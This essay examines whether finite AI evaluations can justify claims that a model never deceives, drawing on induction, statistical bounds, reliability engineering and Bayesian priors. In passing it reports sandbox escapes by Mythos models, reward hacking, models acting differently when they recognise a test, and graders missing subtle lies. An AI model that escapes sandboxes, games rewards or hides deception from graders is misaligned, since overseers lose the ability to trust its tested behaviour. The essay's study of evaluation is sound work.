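# Can finite evaluations warrant universal claims about AI behaviour?

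## What does it mean to say that a model never deceives?

AI evaluation means running an AI model on chosen tasks and scoring what it does. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers evaluate large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots and coding agents. They test both what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it helps with crimes or misleads the people who rely on it. They can run only a limited number of tasks, but customers, regulators and safety teams usually also want to know what the model does in situations that nobody tested.

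A test is one run of a model on one task or conversation, which a grader (a person, a rule or another model) scores for the behaviour in question. An evaluation is a finite set of tests with a scoring rule. A test is clean if the grader did not detect the behaviour, though the behaviour may still have happened. Provisionally, to deceive is to cause a false belief on purpose. Researchers dispute that definition, partly because it is unclear what "on purpose" means for a language model.

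Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests on a model, detects no deception, and releases it. People then use the model a million times. What can the developer justifiably claim about those million uses?

The step from the tests to the uses is an inductive inference, which goes from observed cases to unobserved ones or to a general law. David Hume argued in 1739 that such inferences are not based on any chain of reasoning, and *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument as a dilemma. Inductive inferences seem to rely on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Pure reasoning cannot establish this principle, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Bread that has always nourished people might poison them tomorrow. Experience cannot establish the principle either, since every argument from experience already assumes it. Hume attributed these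 inferences to custom, a natural instinct that he thought served people rather well, and he did not tell people to stop making them. Philosophers still disagree about whether anyone has answered him.

Hume's argument about induction applies equally to bread and to language models, so it cannot distinguish a well-tested model from a badly tested one. That distinction requires a narrower notion, warrant, which is whatever makes it reasonable to accept a conclusion on given evidence. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, sets aside the general problem of induction and applies warrant to a single bounded extension, from a particular result to specified untested cases under specified conditions. The same test result may strongly support a claim about further tests built from the same template but barely support one about open-ended professional work. If Reynolds is right,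 nobody can judge whether 10,000 tests without deception warrant "it never deceives" until someone specifies which cases "never" covers.

### Five claims in one sentence

A speaker can mean at least five different things by it.

The strictest interpretation is the all-inputs claim that no possible input would make the model deceive. Possible inputs include conversations no one will ever have, gibberish, and prompts an attacker would need years to find. Someone who wants protection against determined attackers wants something close to this claim.

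The all-uses claim says that the model will not deceive anyone in any of its million actual uses. This can be true of a model that would deceive on some input, if that input never comes up, and it can be true by luck. Like the all-inputs claim, it is universal, meaning that it allows no exceptions over a stated domain, but its domain is smaller.

A rate claim allows exceptions but limits how often they occur, for example that the model deceives in fewer than one in 10,000 uses. A model within that limit could still deceive almost a hundred times in a million uses, so a rate that looks low in an evaluation can be far from "never".

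"This model does not deceive" can also be a generic claim, like "dogs have four legs". Generic claims describe what is characteristic of something, so a three-legged dog does not make the claim about dogs false. People usually mean something similar when they call a person honest. Some philosophers hold that inductive evidence supports generic claims but not exceptionless ones.

Last, the dispositional claim is that the model has no lasting internal tendency to deceive, whether or not any situation would ever trigger one. A glass is fragile even while it stands in the cupboard, and a model could likewise have a tendency to deceive but go through 10,000 tests and a million uses without meeting the situation that triggers it. A model without any such tendency might still produce a misleading answer by accident. The dispositional claim is therefore about the cause of the behaviour, and a count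 of deceptions is only indirect evidence for or against it.

### Which model, under what conditions

All five claims leave their domain unspecified, starting with what "this model" refers to. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are one underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When those safeguards block a request, Anthropic serves an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A Fable user therefore sometimes reads text that Fable did not write, and tests of the underlying model alone provide no evidence about that text.

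Models also change while keeping the same name. OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-5.6 (the document describing the model's tests and risks) that it continually revises its models. The card's comparison figures for earlier models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in previous cards.

The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a business places ahead of the user's words, also matters. An instruction to sell hard or keep a secret may bring out conduct that a neutral prompt does not. Access to an email account gives a model more ways to mislead people, while access to a search engine gives it more chances to get its facts right. Longer use makes at least one deception more likely. If each reply independently has a one in 100,000 chance of being deceptive, tests of a single reply will nearly always find no deception, yet about 1% of sessions with 1,000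 replies will contain one. "A million uses" could mean a million replies or a million sessions, which in this example would contain a thousand times as many replies.

These conditions affect the five claims to different degrees. The all-inputs claim covers every system prompt, if the system prompt counts as part of the input. The all-uses claim depends on what people do with the model. A rate has no definite value until someone specifies the deployment distribution, the mix of situations the model will meet in real use. For example, a model might deceive nobody about homework but deceive a fair number of people in sales negotiations, so its overall rate would depend on how much of its use was sales negotiation. The generic claim depends heavily on which situations count as normal. The dispositional claim is the least sensitive to prompts and tools, because the model would keep the same disposition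 from one setting to another, but further training can change that disposition.

Reynolds points out that ordinary nouns hide these gaps. When a developer tests "the model" and a firm uses "the model", the shared word makes two different objects look like one.

### Why "never" has to mean negligibly often

The strictest reading of "never", a probability of exactly zero, cannot be right for most language models because of how they produce text.

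A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T, the temperature, is a positive number that controls how evenly the probability spreads over the tokens. The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. An exponential is never zero, so every token has a positive probability at every step. The probability of a finite string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what came before, so it is also positive. Any finite string that fits within the length limit, including any lie, therefore has some chance of appearing after any input. The chance may be tiny. For example, a string of fifty tokens, each with a probability of one in a million, has a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰.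 But no model, however honest, can meet a standard that requires the probability of a lie to be zero.

Many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which is called truncation, or always choose the most likely token. Some strings then have a probability of exactly zero, but this doesn't guarantee that the model never deceives in the strict sense. Both methods exclude tokens based on likelihood rather than honesty, so the model can still produce a deceptive string if its tokens are likely enough.

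A false sentence produced by a fluke of sampling is arguably not deception, since nothing produced it on purpose. But many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and by the same argument there is a positive probability that such a model will write out a plan to mislead the user and then do so. Whether even that would amount to a purpose is part of the dispute over the definition of deception.

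For a model that samples its outputs, "never" can sensibly mean only "negligibly often". If the chance of deception is p in each use and the uses are independent, the chance of no deception in N uses is (1 − p)ᴺ. With p at one in a million, the chance of no deception in a million uses is only about 37%. Raising that chance to 99% requires p to be about one in a hundred million. In practice, then, the claim that a model never deceives becomes a requirement that its rate of deception be very low. How low depends on the number of uses and the risk the speaker will accept.

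### One counterexample against any number of clean tests

One clear case of deception disproves the claim that a model never deceives, but no finite number of clean tests can prove it, because the model could still deceive in the next case. Karl Popper built much of his philosophy of science on this asymmetry between disproving and proving universal claims.

A single deception can refute only the universal claims. One deception in a million uses is well below a ceiling of one in 10,000, and it leaves a generic claim about as true as before. It may count heavily or hardly at all against the dispositional claim, depending on what caused it. A deception during testing refutes the universal claim about all inputs but not the one about all uses, since the tested conversation need not be among the million that people go on to have.

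The all-uses claim could in principle be proved by checking all million uses afterwards, though by then there would be nothing left to infer. The all-inputs claim cannot be proved even this way. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different inputs of 1,000 tokens each, and a model that samples might answer the same input differently the second time.

A counterexample to the claim that a model never deceives must also be clear. It depends on a grader's verdict, and a developer who dislikes the verdict can reply that the behaviour was not really deception. For the counterexample to refute the claim, the parties need to have agreed beforehand on what counts as deception.

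### The "hallucination-free" legal tools

A similar dispute has already taken place over AI tools for lawyers, though it concerned hallucination, in which a language model makes up false information, rather than deception. Lawyers had faced sanctions for filing briefs that cited invented cases. Vendors of legal research tools advertised a solution, in which the tool retrieves documents from a legal database and a language model writes an answer from them. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said the technique cut hallucinations "to nearly zero", and Casetext said its product "does not make up facts". Reynolds observes that the vendors based this confidence on how they had built the tools.

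Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, noted that no vendor had published evidence for these statements. They ran the first preregistered evaluation of such tools, fixing their questions and method before they collected the results. They put 202 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or falsely claimed that a source supported it. Each tool hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions.

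How far this undermines a vendor's claim depends on the claim. The LexisNexis promise is universal in form, so one bad linked citation would refute it. "Nearly zero" describes a rate without giving a number, and the measured rate depends on the choice of questions. Magesh and colleagues modelled their questions on real research but also looked for ones that retrieval would not easily fix. Of these questions, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, and 22 contained a false premise. A lawyer with more routine questions might see a lower share of bad answers. The researchers also tested the products in the first half of 2024, so the percentages don't show how current versions perform. Still, a rate of 17% on realistic questions is hard to reconcile with "nearly zero". Casetext's "does not make up facts" could be read as a generic claim, and the study did not test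 Casetext's product.

A company that makes a universal promise cannot excuse a failure by saying that the question was unusually hard, but it can defend the promise by defining its terms narrowly. When a user asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, the LexisNexis tool cited a real case that another judge had decided. The citation was hallucination-free in the narrow sense that it led to a real document. Magesh and colleagues reject this definition because a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against school segregation, would also meet it. After their tests, LexisNexis released a second version of its tool and said that it was promising "not perfection" but only that all linked citations would be hallucination-free. If that promise is read narrowly enough, it is nearly impossible to break, but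 it is then of little use to a lawyer who needs the answer to be right.

### What developers claim in late 2026

The developers of the largest models choose their words with more care, and their statements fall under different readings.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Misalignment is a mismatch between a model's goals or conduct and what its developers intend, such as a standing tendency to deceive them. The claim gives the probability that a model has a certain disposition, which is easy to misread as the rate at which it misbehaves. A model with a 1% chance of being pervasively deceptive will most likely never deceive anyone, but otherwise it will deceive a great deal. By contrast, a model that deceives in 1% of its uses will deceive about 10,000 times in a million uses. For misalignment that depends on context,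 Anthropic claims only that the expected harm is low, which is compatible with such misalignment being present.

Unlike a universal claim, a graded claim of this kind can be adjusted by degrees in response to bad news. In its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low", citing the recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

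Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". This phrase is harder to classify because it can be read either as a summary of what testers saw in a finite evaluation or as a dispositional claim about the model. Inferring the second from the first is the inductive step that needs a warrant.

The best recent example of a rate stated with the domain it applies to concerns sandbox escape rather than deception. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Help Net Security reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping, so the 3.1% applies only to that test set and is not an estimate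 for ordinary work.

OpenAI's published wording for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, is looser. OpenAI's safety overview says that Astra "responds more safely" than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, a generic comparison that could hold whether Astra fails once in a hundred requests or once in a million. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* calls Astra "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world". This claim specifies neither a domain nor a rate, and it is difficult to think of a test result that would contradict it.

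OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety update from October, has separate sections on deceptive interactions with users and on what OpenAI calls "blocker deception". A clean test result in one section does not establish a clean result in the other without further argument. Similarly, the developer with 10,000 clean tests knows only that the graders found none of the kinds of deception they were looking for.

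## How much does a long run of clean tests show?

Suppose first that the graders catch every deception, so 10,000 clean tests mean 10,000 conversations without deception. If each test independently has probability p of deception, the probability that n tests are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that deceives often would almost never pass all 10,000 tests, but one that deceives very rarely usually would, and its results would then be the same as those of a model that never deceives.

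To put a number on this, statisticians usually look for the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. For 10,000 clean tests, it is about 3 in 10,000. A model that deceived people at that rate would do so about 300 times in a million uses.

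| True rate of deception | Chance of 10,000 clean tests | Expected deceptions in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 1,000 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 5% | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1 |

The clean run is strong evidence against a failure rate of one in 1,000 but almost no evidence against a rate of one in 100,000, since a model with the lower rate would pass nine times out of ten.

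The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound of 3 in 10,000, fewer than 5% of such evaluations would come out clean. It is not the probability that this model's rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on how plausible each rate was before the testing. The bound is also not an estimate of the rate, which could be zero.

If a developer wants to promise a million uses without any deception, p must be no higher than about 5 in 100 million for the promise to have at least a 95% chance of holding. To be 95% confident that p is that low, the developer needs about 58 million clean tests, or 5,800 times as many as it has. Each additional use covered by the promise requires about 58 more clean tests, so a billion uses would take 58 billion. A developer therefore cannot run enough tests to support this promise for a widely used product.

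### What the bound takes for granted

All of these figures assume a reliable grader, independent tests, tests drawn from the deployment distribution, and a model that stays the same.

If the grader catches only 80% of deceptions, a test reveals one with probability 0.8p, and the bound rises to 3/(0.8n). After 10,000 clean tests, that allows about 375 deceptions in a million uses, and the 58 million tests become 73 million. The correction is modest, but it requires knowing the grader's catch rate. To measure that rate, the developer needs deceptions already identified by other means, which are probably the easier ones to spot. If the grader reaches 80% by catching every crude lie and missing every subtle one, no number of clean tests can limit the rate of subtle lies.

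Graders also raise false alarms. A grader that wrongly flags one honest conversation in 1,000 will flag about ten in 10,000, and the run counts as clean only after someone has reviewed and dismissed the flags. A developer hoping for a clean result might dismiss correct flags too.

A set of tests often contains fewer independent observations than tests, because evaluators can produce tests in bulk by varying a template. If 10,000 tests come from 100 templates, and the model treats all versions of a template alike, the developer has only 100 independent observations. The upper bound on the deception rate is then about 3%, which allows 30,000 deceptions in a million uses.

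Matching the deployment distribution is harder. Many evaluators deliberately pick difficult or adversarial prompts, which helps them find failures but is a poor way to measure how common those failures are. OpenAI has tried to draw its tests from real use instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the rates with those they measured after release.

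The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted). The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, and less to changes in what users asked. If the developer's tests understated deception by the same factor, its bound of 3 in 10,000 would become about 63 in 10,000. Moving from 95% to 99% confidence raises the bound only from 3/n to 4.6/n. For a large evaluation, the mismatch between tests and use may therefore matter much more than the sampling error that the formula covers. Mismatch can also arise because a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

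A change to the model violates the remaining assumption. If a developer finds a deception in test 6,000, retrains the model and then runs 4,000 clean tests, only those 4,000 were run on the model it now plans to release. Conditions also change after release. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while a model was in service than they changed when the next model replaced it, though updates to the system prompt may explain part of this.

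### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced the same arithmetic decades ago with aircraft and nuclear plants. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how anyone could show that a program met a requirement such as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, a figure regulators used for civil aircraft. This requirement is less demanding than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years at that failure rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

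They assumed that the program fails at a constant average rate and that the observer begins by treating every rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of a further t hours without failure is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000. The engineers would have to watch it run without failing for 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years, to get even odds of another 10⁹. If the same formula is applied to tests instead of hours, the developer with 10,000 clean tests has about a 1% chance of a million uses without deception.

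Littlewood and Strigini admit that this starting point is unrealistic. But starting with more confidence helps less than one might hope. Suppose an observer can test a system for only 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. The observer must have thought the chance was nearly even before the test. Most of the final confidence then comes from the prior belief rather than the test.

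Finding and fixing faults one by one has diminishing returns. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The common faults appear first and engineers remove them, which leaves a large number of faults that each appear very rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. The same could plausibly happen to a developer who trains away each deception that testers find. Each fix may also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can give confidence that it has not.

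Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, or one failure every 10¹⁰ hours on average. Testing a single copy until it failed would take 1,141,550 years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

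They also examined a popular way round the problem, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in ten billion hours, so ordinary testing would seem enough to establish ultra-high reliability. But suppose that hard inputs make several versions fail at once, and the true rate of joint failure is one in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would most likely show no joint failure, and an engineer who took this as proof of independence would overstate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, joint errors were much more common than independence would predict.

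An AI developer who combines two graders faces the same difficulty. If each misses 20% of deceptions and their misses are independent, together they miss only 4%. But a lie subtle enough to fool one grader is more likely than average to fool the other, especially if both are language models with similar training.

Aviation's time scales do not apply directly to language models, because flight software has to run in real time, whereas a developer can run thousands of conversations with a model at once. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system receiving one input a month would need only 16 days of testing if engineers could check each input in a tenth of a second. For a well-funded developer, 58 million short conversations would probably be expensive but possible.

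Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back at their argument after 20 years and described such a change. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the main doubts were now about the test equipment and the "oracle", the software tester's name for whatever decides if an output is correct. An AI evaluation's grader is an oracle in this sense, and it is usually much less trustworthy than a check on a reactor's shutdown system. Littlewood and Strigini still considered their basic message valid, but they objected to readers who had taken a fixed limit from it, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. How much anyone can show depends on the system and the available evidence. In hindsight, they would also have put more weight on confidence in each claim, including the probability that a system is perfect and will never fail.

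### Do the tests have to be a random sample?

The calculations so far assume that the tests are a random sample of real use, and no developer can be certain that they are. According to one defence of induction, developers don't need to be certain.

Donald Williams proposed the argument in 1947, and David Stove refined it in 1986. Campbell and Franklin defend it in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction* (2004), but concede that few philosophers have accepted it. The argument begins with a barrel of 100 balls, of which 99 are red. Someone who knows only this should be 99% confident of drawing a red one. A second barrel holds 100,000 balls, a third of them blue, a third yellow and a third black. It can be proved that the great majority of possible samples of 1,000 balls contain the colours in roughly those proportions. The same is true for any proportions, provided the sample is large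 and the population finite.

The next step in the argument is to reverse this claim: if most large samples resemble their population, the population resembles most of its large samples. Observing 1,000 ravens is like drawing one sample from an enormous barrel that contains every possible sample of 1,000 ravens, most of which are representative. So if 95% of the observed ravens are black, probably about 95% of all ravens are. Defenders of the argument believe that it escapes Hume's dilemma because it relies on counting, without the assumption that nature is uniform.

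Critics reply that it matters how the sample was collected. Marcus Giaquinto imagined that many ravens are not black but live in remote places where people seldom see them. Most possible samples of ravens would then be mixed, but the samples people collect would be mostly black. Other critics added that only induction could show that a sample is fair, which brings back Hume's problem.

Campbell and Franklin answer that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. They argue that people can rely on a sample without knowing that it is unbiased, as long as they have no good reason to think it biased. Suppose a dog picks the ball from the barrel with 99 red ones. If someone has trained the dog to avoid red balls, nobody should expect a red ball. But the mere possibility of such training is no reason to stop expecting red, because someone could equally well have trained the dog to avoid yellow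 or blue balls.

They add that believers in random sampling reason in the same way: most large random samples are representative, this is a large random sample, so it is probably representative. Without the word "random", the premises are still true and the argument has the same form. A critic could respond that a random procedure gives every sample an equal chance of selection, whereas counting the possible samples does not. The argument then depends on whether someone who knows nothing about the selection should treat all samples as equally likely, which is probably the underlying disagreement.

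This dispute matters much less in AI evaluation, where there are usually real grounds for suspicion. Developers choose the test prompts, and none of the tests is among the million uses. Some developers also retrain a model on the failures a test suite reveals, then rerun the suite. This is close to training the dog, since it removes failures from exactly the cases the developer will sample. Campbell and Franklin agree that suspicious circumstances should lower confidence. They discuss a sealed room from which someone passes out balls one at a time, and accept that an observer should hesitate to generalise because the person inside may be choosing which balls to show. A customer who sees only the results a vendor decided to publish is in a similar position.

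Even with a fair sample, the argument supports only "nearly all", not "all". A representative sample has roughly the same proportions as its population, so a sample with no deceptions can be representative of a population with very few. If a million uses include exactly one deception, 99% of the possible samples of 10,000 uses don't contain it. The developer's clean sample is therefore typical of both a population with one deception and a population with none, and the rule that most samples are representative gives no reason to favour either. The population would need about 300 deceptions before a clean sample of 10,000 became as rare as one in 20.

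### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A count of clean tests doesn't show how close each test came to failing. Two prompts may both get honest replies even though one had a one in 50 chance of getting a deceptive reply and the other had a one in a billion chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, they use these probabilities to predict failures that have not yet happened.

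Their method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. It then takes the ten highest scores in the evaluation. Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reason to expect that among the highest scores log S often follows a nearly straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

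The researchers fit a and b to the ten points and extend the line. On the extended line, only one prompt in n scores above −(log n + b)/a. Converting that score back into a probability gives a forecast for the riskiest of n prompts.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of one in 1,000. If the line continues, every tenfold increase in prompts replaces the highest probability with its square root. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts would then have a 3% chance of causing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 100,000 about an 18% chance. An evaluation of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would almost certainly be clean, even though its scores would already indicate a much higher risk among larger sets of prompts.

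Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of prompt-set sizes they tried, 72% did. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They also generated 100,000 system prompts and measured how often each led a model to choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability in that test were off by 0.05 on average.

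These are good results for events that nobody has observed, but the evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same distribution, and no attacker adapted to the model. The simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times the size of the evaluation. Chance can also change the slope of a line fitted to only ten scores. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one sentence or keyword, which researchers can compute directly from the model's token probabilities. Deception can be worded in countless ways, so a developer would have to sample many replies to each prompt and have a grader judge them, and the grader's errors would affect the forecast.

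Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined how the extrapolation goes wrong. The extrapolation assumes that the line stays straight up to the size of the deployment, and that the evaluation already contains the most dangerous kinds of prompt. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to misbehave. An evaluation of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, but ten billion uses would contain about a hundred. If the common prompts carry little information about the rare ones, no forecast based on the common prompts can be accurate. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts that a public dataset marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

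That finding is more worrying than the earlier error rates, because every error was in the unsafe direction. The models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the prompts came from a single dataset, so the finding may not hold everywhere. Their remedy is to train the model itself until the forecast fits, which cut the squared error by factors of 14 and about 60 in their two main experiments. They warn that a model trained this way might lower its measured risk without becoming safer.

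Another family of methods makes failures more frequent, then corrects the estimate for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes how to alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies more readily. The researchers sample from the altered model and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This technique, importance sampling, can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies, whereas 500 replies from the original model would most likely contain no harmful ones. Each estimate applies to a single prompt, so a developer still needs a realistic mix of prompts to estimate the rate in deployment.

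Other methods published in 2026 need less access to the model or less preparation. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) requires neither retraining nor altered models. It examines partial replies and shifts the sampling effort towards those that seem to be heading for the rare event. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) treats the model as a black box and estimates, for twelve models, how often ordinary prompts lead to extreme consumption of computing resources. A computer can measure consumption directly, which makes it an easier target than deception.

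These estimates are all less secure than the simple bound of 3/n, which follows from its assumptions by arithmetic alone. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises the earlier rare-event methods for lacking a theoretical guarantee of accuracy, and proposes a way to supply one. The lack of a guarantee matters most when researchers do not know all the ways the model can fail. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that importance sampling breaks down if the altered model rarely produces a kind of failure that accounts for much of the original model's risk. For instance, an altered model that tells crude lies might almost never produce the careful half-truths that the original would use. The estimate for deception would then usually be too low, and the sampled replies might show no sign of the error.

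## Can evidence ever make an exceptionless claim probable?

A limit on how often a model deceives always leaves room for exceptions. An evaluator can use Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability that there are none. The calculation starts with the prior, the probability of the claim before the tests, and updates it by comparing how likely the results would be if the claim were true with how likely they would be if it were false. This gives the posterior, the probability of the claim after the tests.

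Pierre-Simon Laplace used the simplest prior in 1774, when he treated every possible rate as equally likely. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for hours without failure rests on the same assumption. If every rate of deception p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the probability of n clean tests is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over that range, which is 1/(n + 1). Dividing the probability of n + m clean tests by the probability of n gives the chance that the next m tests will also be clean:

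(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 10,000 clean tests, the next test has a 99.99% chance of being clean, but the chance that the next million uses will all be clean is only about 1%, and for the next billion it is about 0.001%. This chance approaches zero as the number of future uses grows.

Laplace illustrated his rule with the sunrise. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, recounts that Laplace took the sun to have risen daily for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the chance of its failing to rise tomorrow at one in 1,826,215. By the same rule, the chance that it rises every day for another 5,000 years is only about 50%.

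Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, trace the long history of complaints about this result. In 1847 Augustus De Morgan considered a case with 100 instances examined and 1,000 remaining. The rule gives odds of 1,000 to 101 against the remaining instances all being like the first 100. De Morgan accepted the arithmetic but regarded such figures as minimum values, for someone who knows only the run of instances. Harold Jeffreys complained in 1939 that the rule "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's".

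The same prior can make it probable that the rate of deception is low, but not that it is exactly zero. The probability that the rate is at most ε after n clean tests is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹. For 10,000 tests and a rate of 3 in 10,000, this is 95%, so someone who accepts Laplace's prior may read the zero-failure bound as a probability. But when ε is zero, the formula gives zero, whatever n is. A single point on a continuous scale has no width, so a uniform prior gives it zero probability, and updating with Bayes' theorem only multiplies that zero, so it stays zero. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of an observer with this prior who has seen a million ravens, all black, and is still certain that not all ravens are black.

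Hutter shows that much the same problem arises even when the number of possible ravens is finite. The universal claim becomes probable only after the observer has checked a large share of the population. The developer would need 99 million clean tests for a 99% chance that a million uses would all be clean.

### Why Carnap's system gives universal claims no chance

Rudolf Carnap tried to base inductive probabilities on general rules of reasoning, so that nobody would have to pick a prior by taste. His rules included two restrictions on what can matter. The order of the observations makes no difference, and the chance that the next case is of a given type depends only on how many cases the observer has seen and how many of them were of that type. The logician W. E. Johnson had already worked out the consequences in the 1920s. If there are at least three types, every finite sequence is possible,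 and past cases carry some information about future ones, the chance that the next case is of type j must be

(nⱼ + kⱼ) / (n + k)

Here nⱼ is the number of cases of type j among the n observed, kⱼ is a positive constant for that type, and k is the sum of the constants. If there are two types and both constants are 1, the formula becomes Laplace's rule.

After n clean tests, the chance that the next one shows deception is therefore a constant divided by n + k. This chance shrinks as clean tests accumulate, but so slowly that an endless series is certain to contain an exception, because the sum 1/n + 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) and so on grows without limit. A universal claim over an infinite domain thus has probability zero before the first test and after any number of clean ones.

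Carnap defended his system by arguing that people don't need universal laws. An engineer who builds a bridge only needs confidence that a law will hold in the next few instances, and Carnap's system can provide high confidence of that kind. The defence works less well for a widely used AI model, because a developer can be 99.99% confident that the model will behave as claimed in its next use but only 1% confident that it will do so in all of the next million.

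### Giving the claim a positive prior

Dorothy Wrinch and Jeffreys argued in 1921 that a universal claim needs a positive probability of its own from the start. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out a specific rule in 1932. The simplest version assigns a 50% prior probability to a failure rate of exactly zero and spreads the other 50% uniformly over all rates. A clean run of n tests is certain if the universal claim is true and has a probability of 1/(n + 1) if it is false. The run therefore multiplies the odds on the claim by n + 1, which is called the Bayes factor. The claim's posterior probability is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 99.99% after 10,000 clean tests.

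Haldane's prior makes a large difference even for small samples. Wagenmakers and colleagues calculate that after ten clean tests, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance that the next eleven will be clean, whereas Haldane's prior gives 96%. Under Haldane's prior, the chance of an exception on the next test after n clean ones is 1/(n + 2)². These chances have a finite sum even over an endless series, so the probability that every test is clean stays above zero.

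Anyone who adopts a uniform prior is certain before the first test that the universal claim is false. Jeffreys could therefore answer the charge that he puts the desired conclusion into the prior by saying that the uniform prior is not neutral either. The statistician Dennis Lindley recommended reserving a probability of zero for logical impossibilities, so that evidence can always change people's minds.

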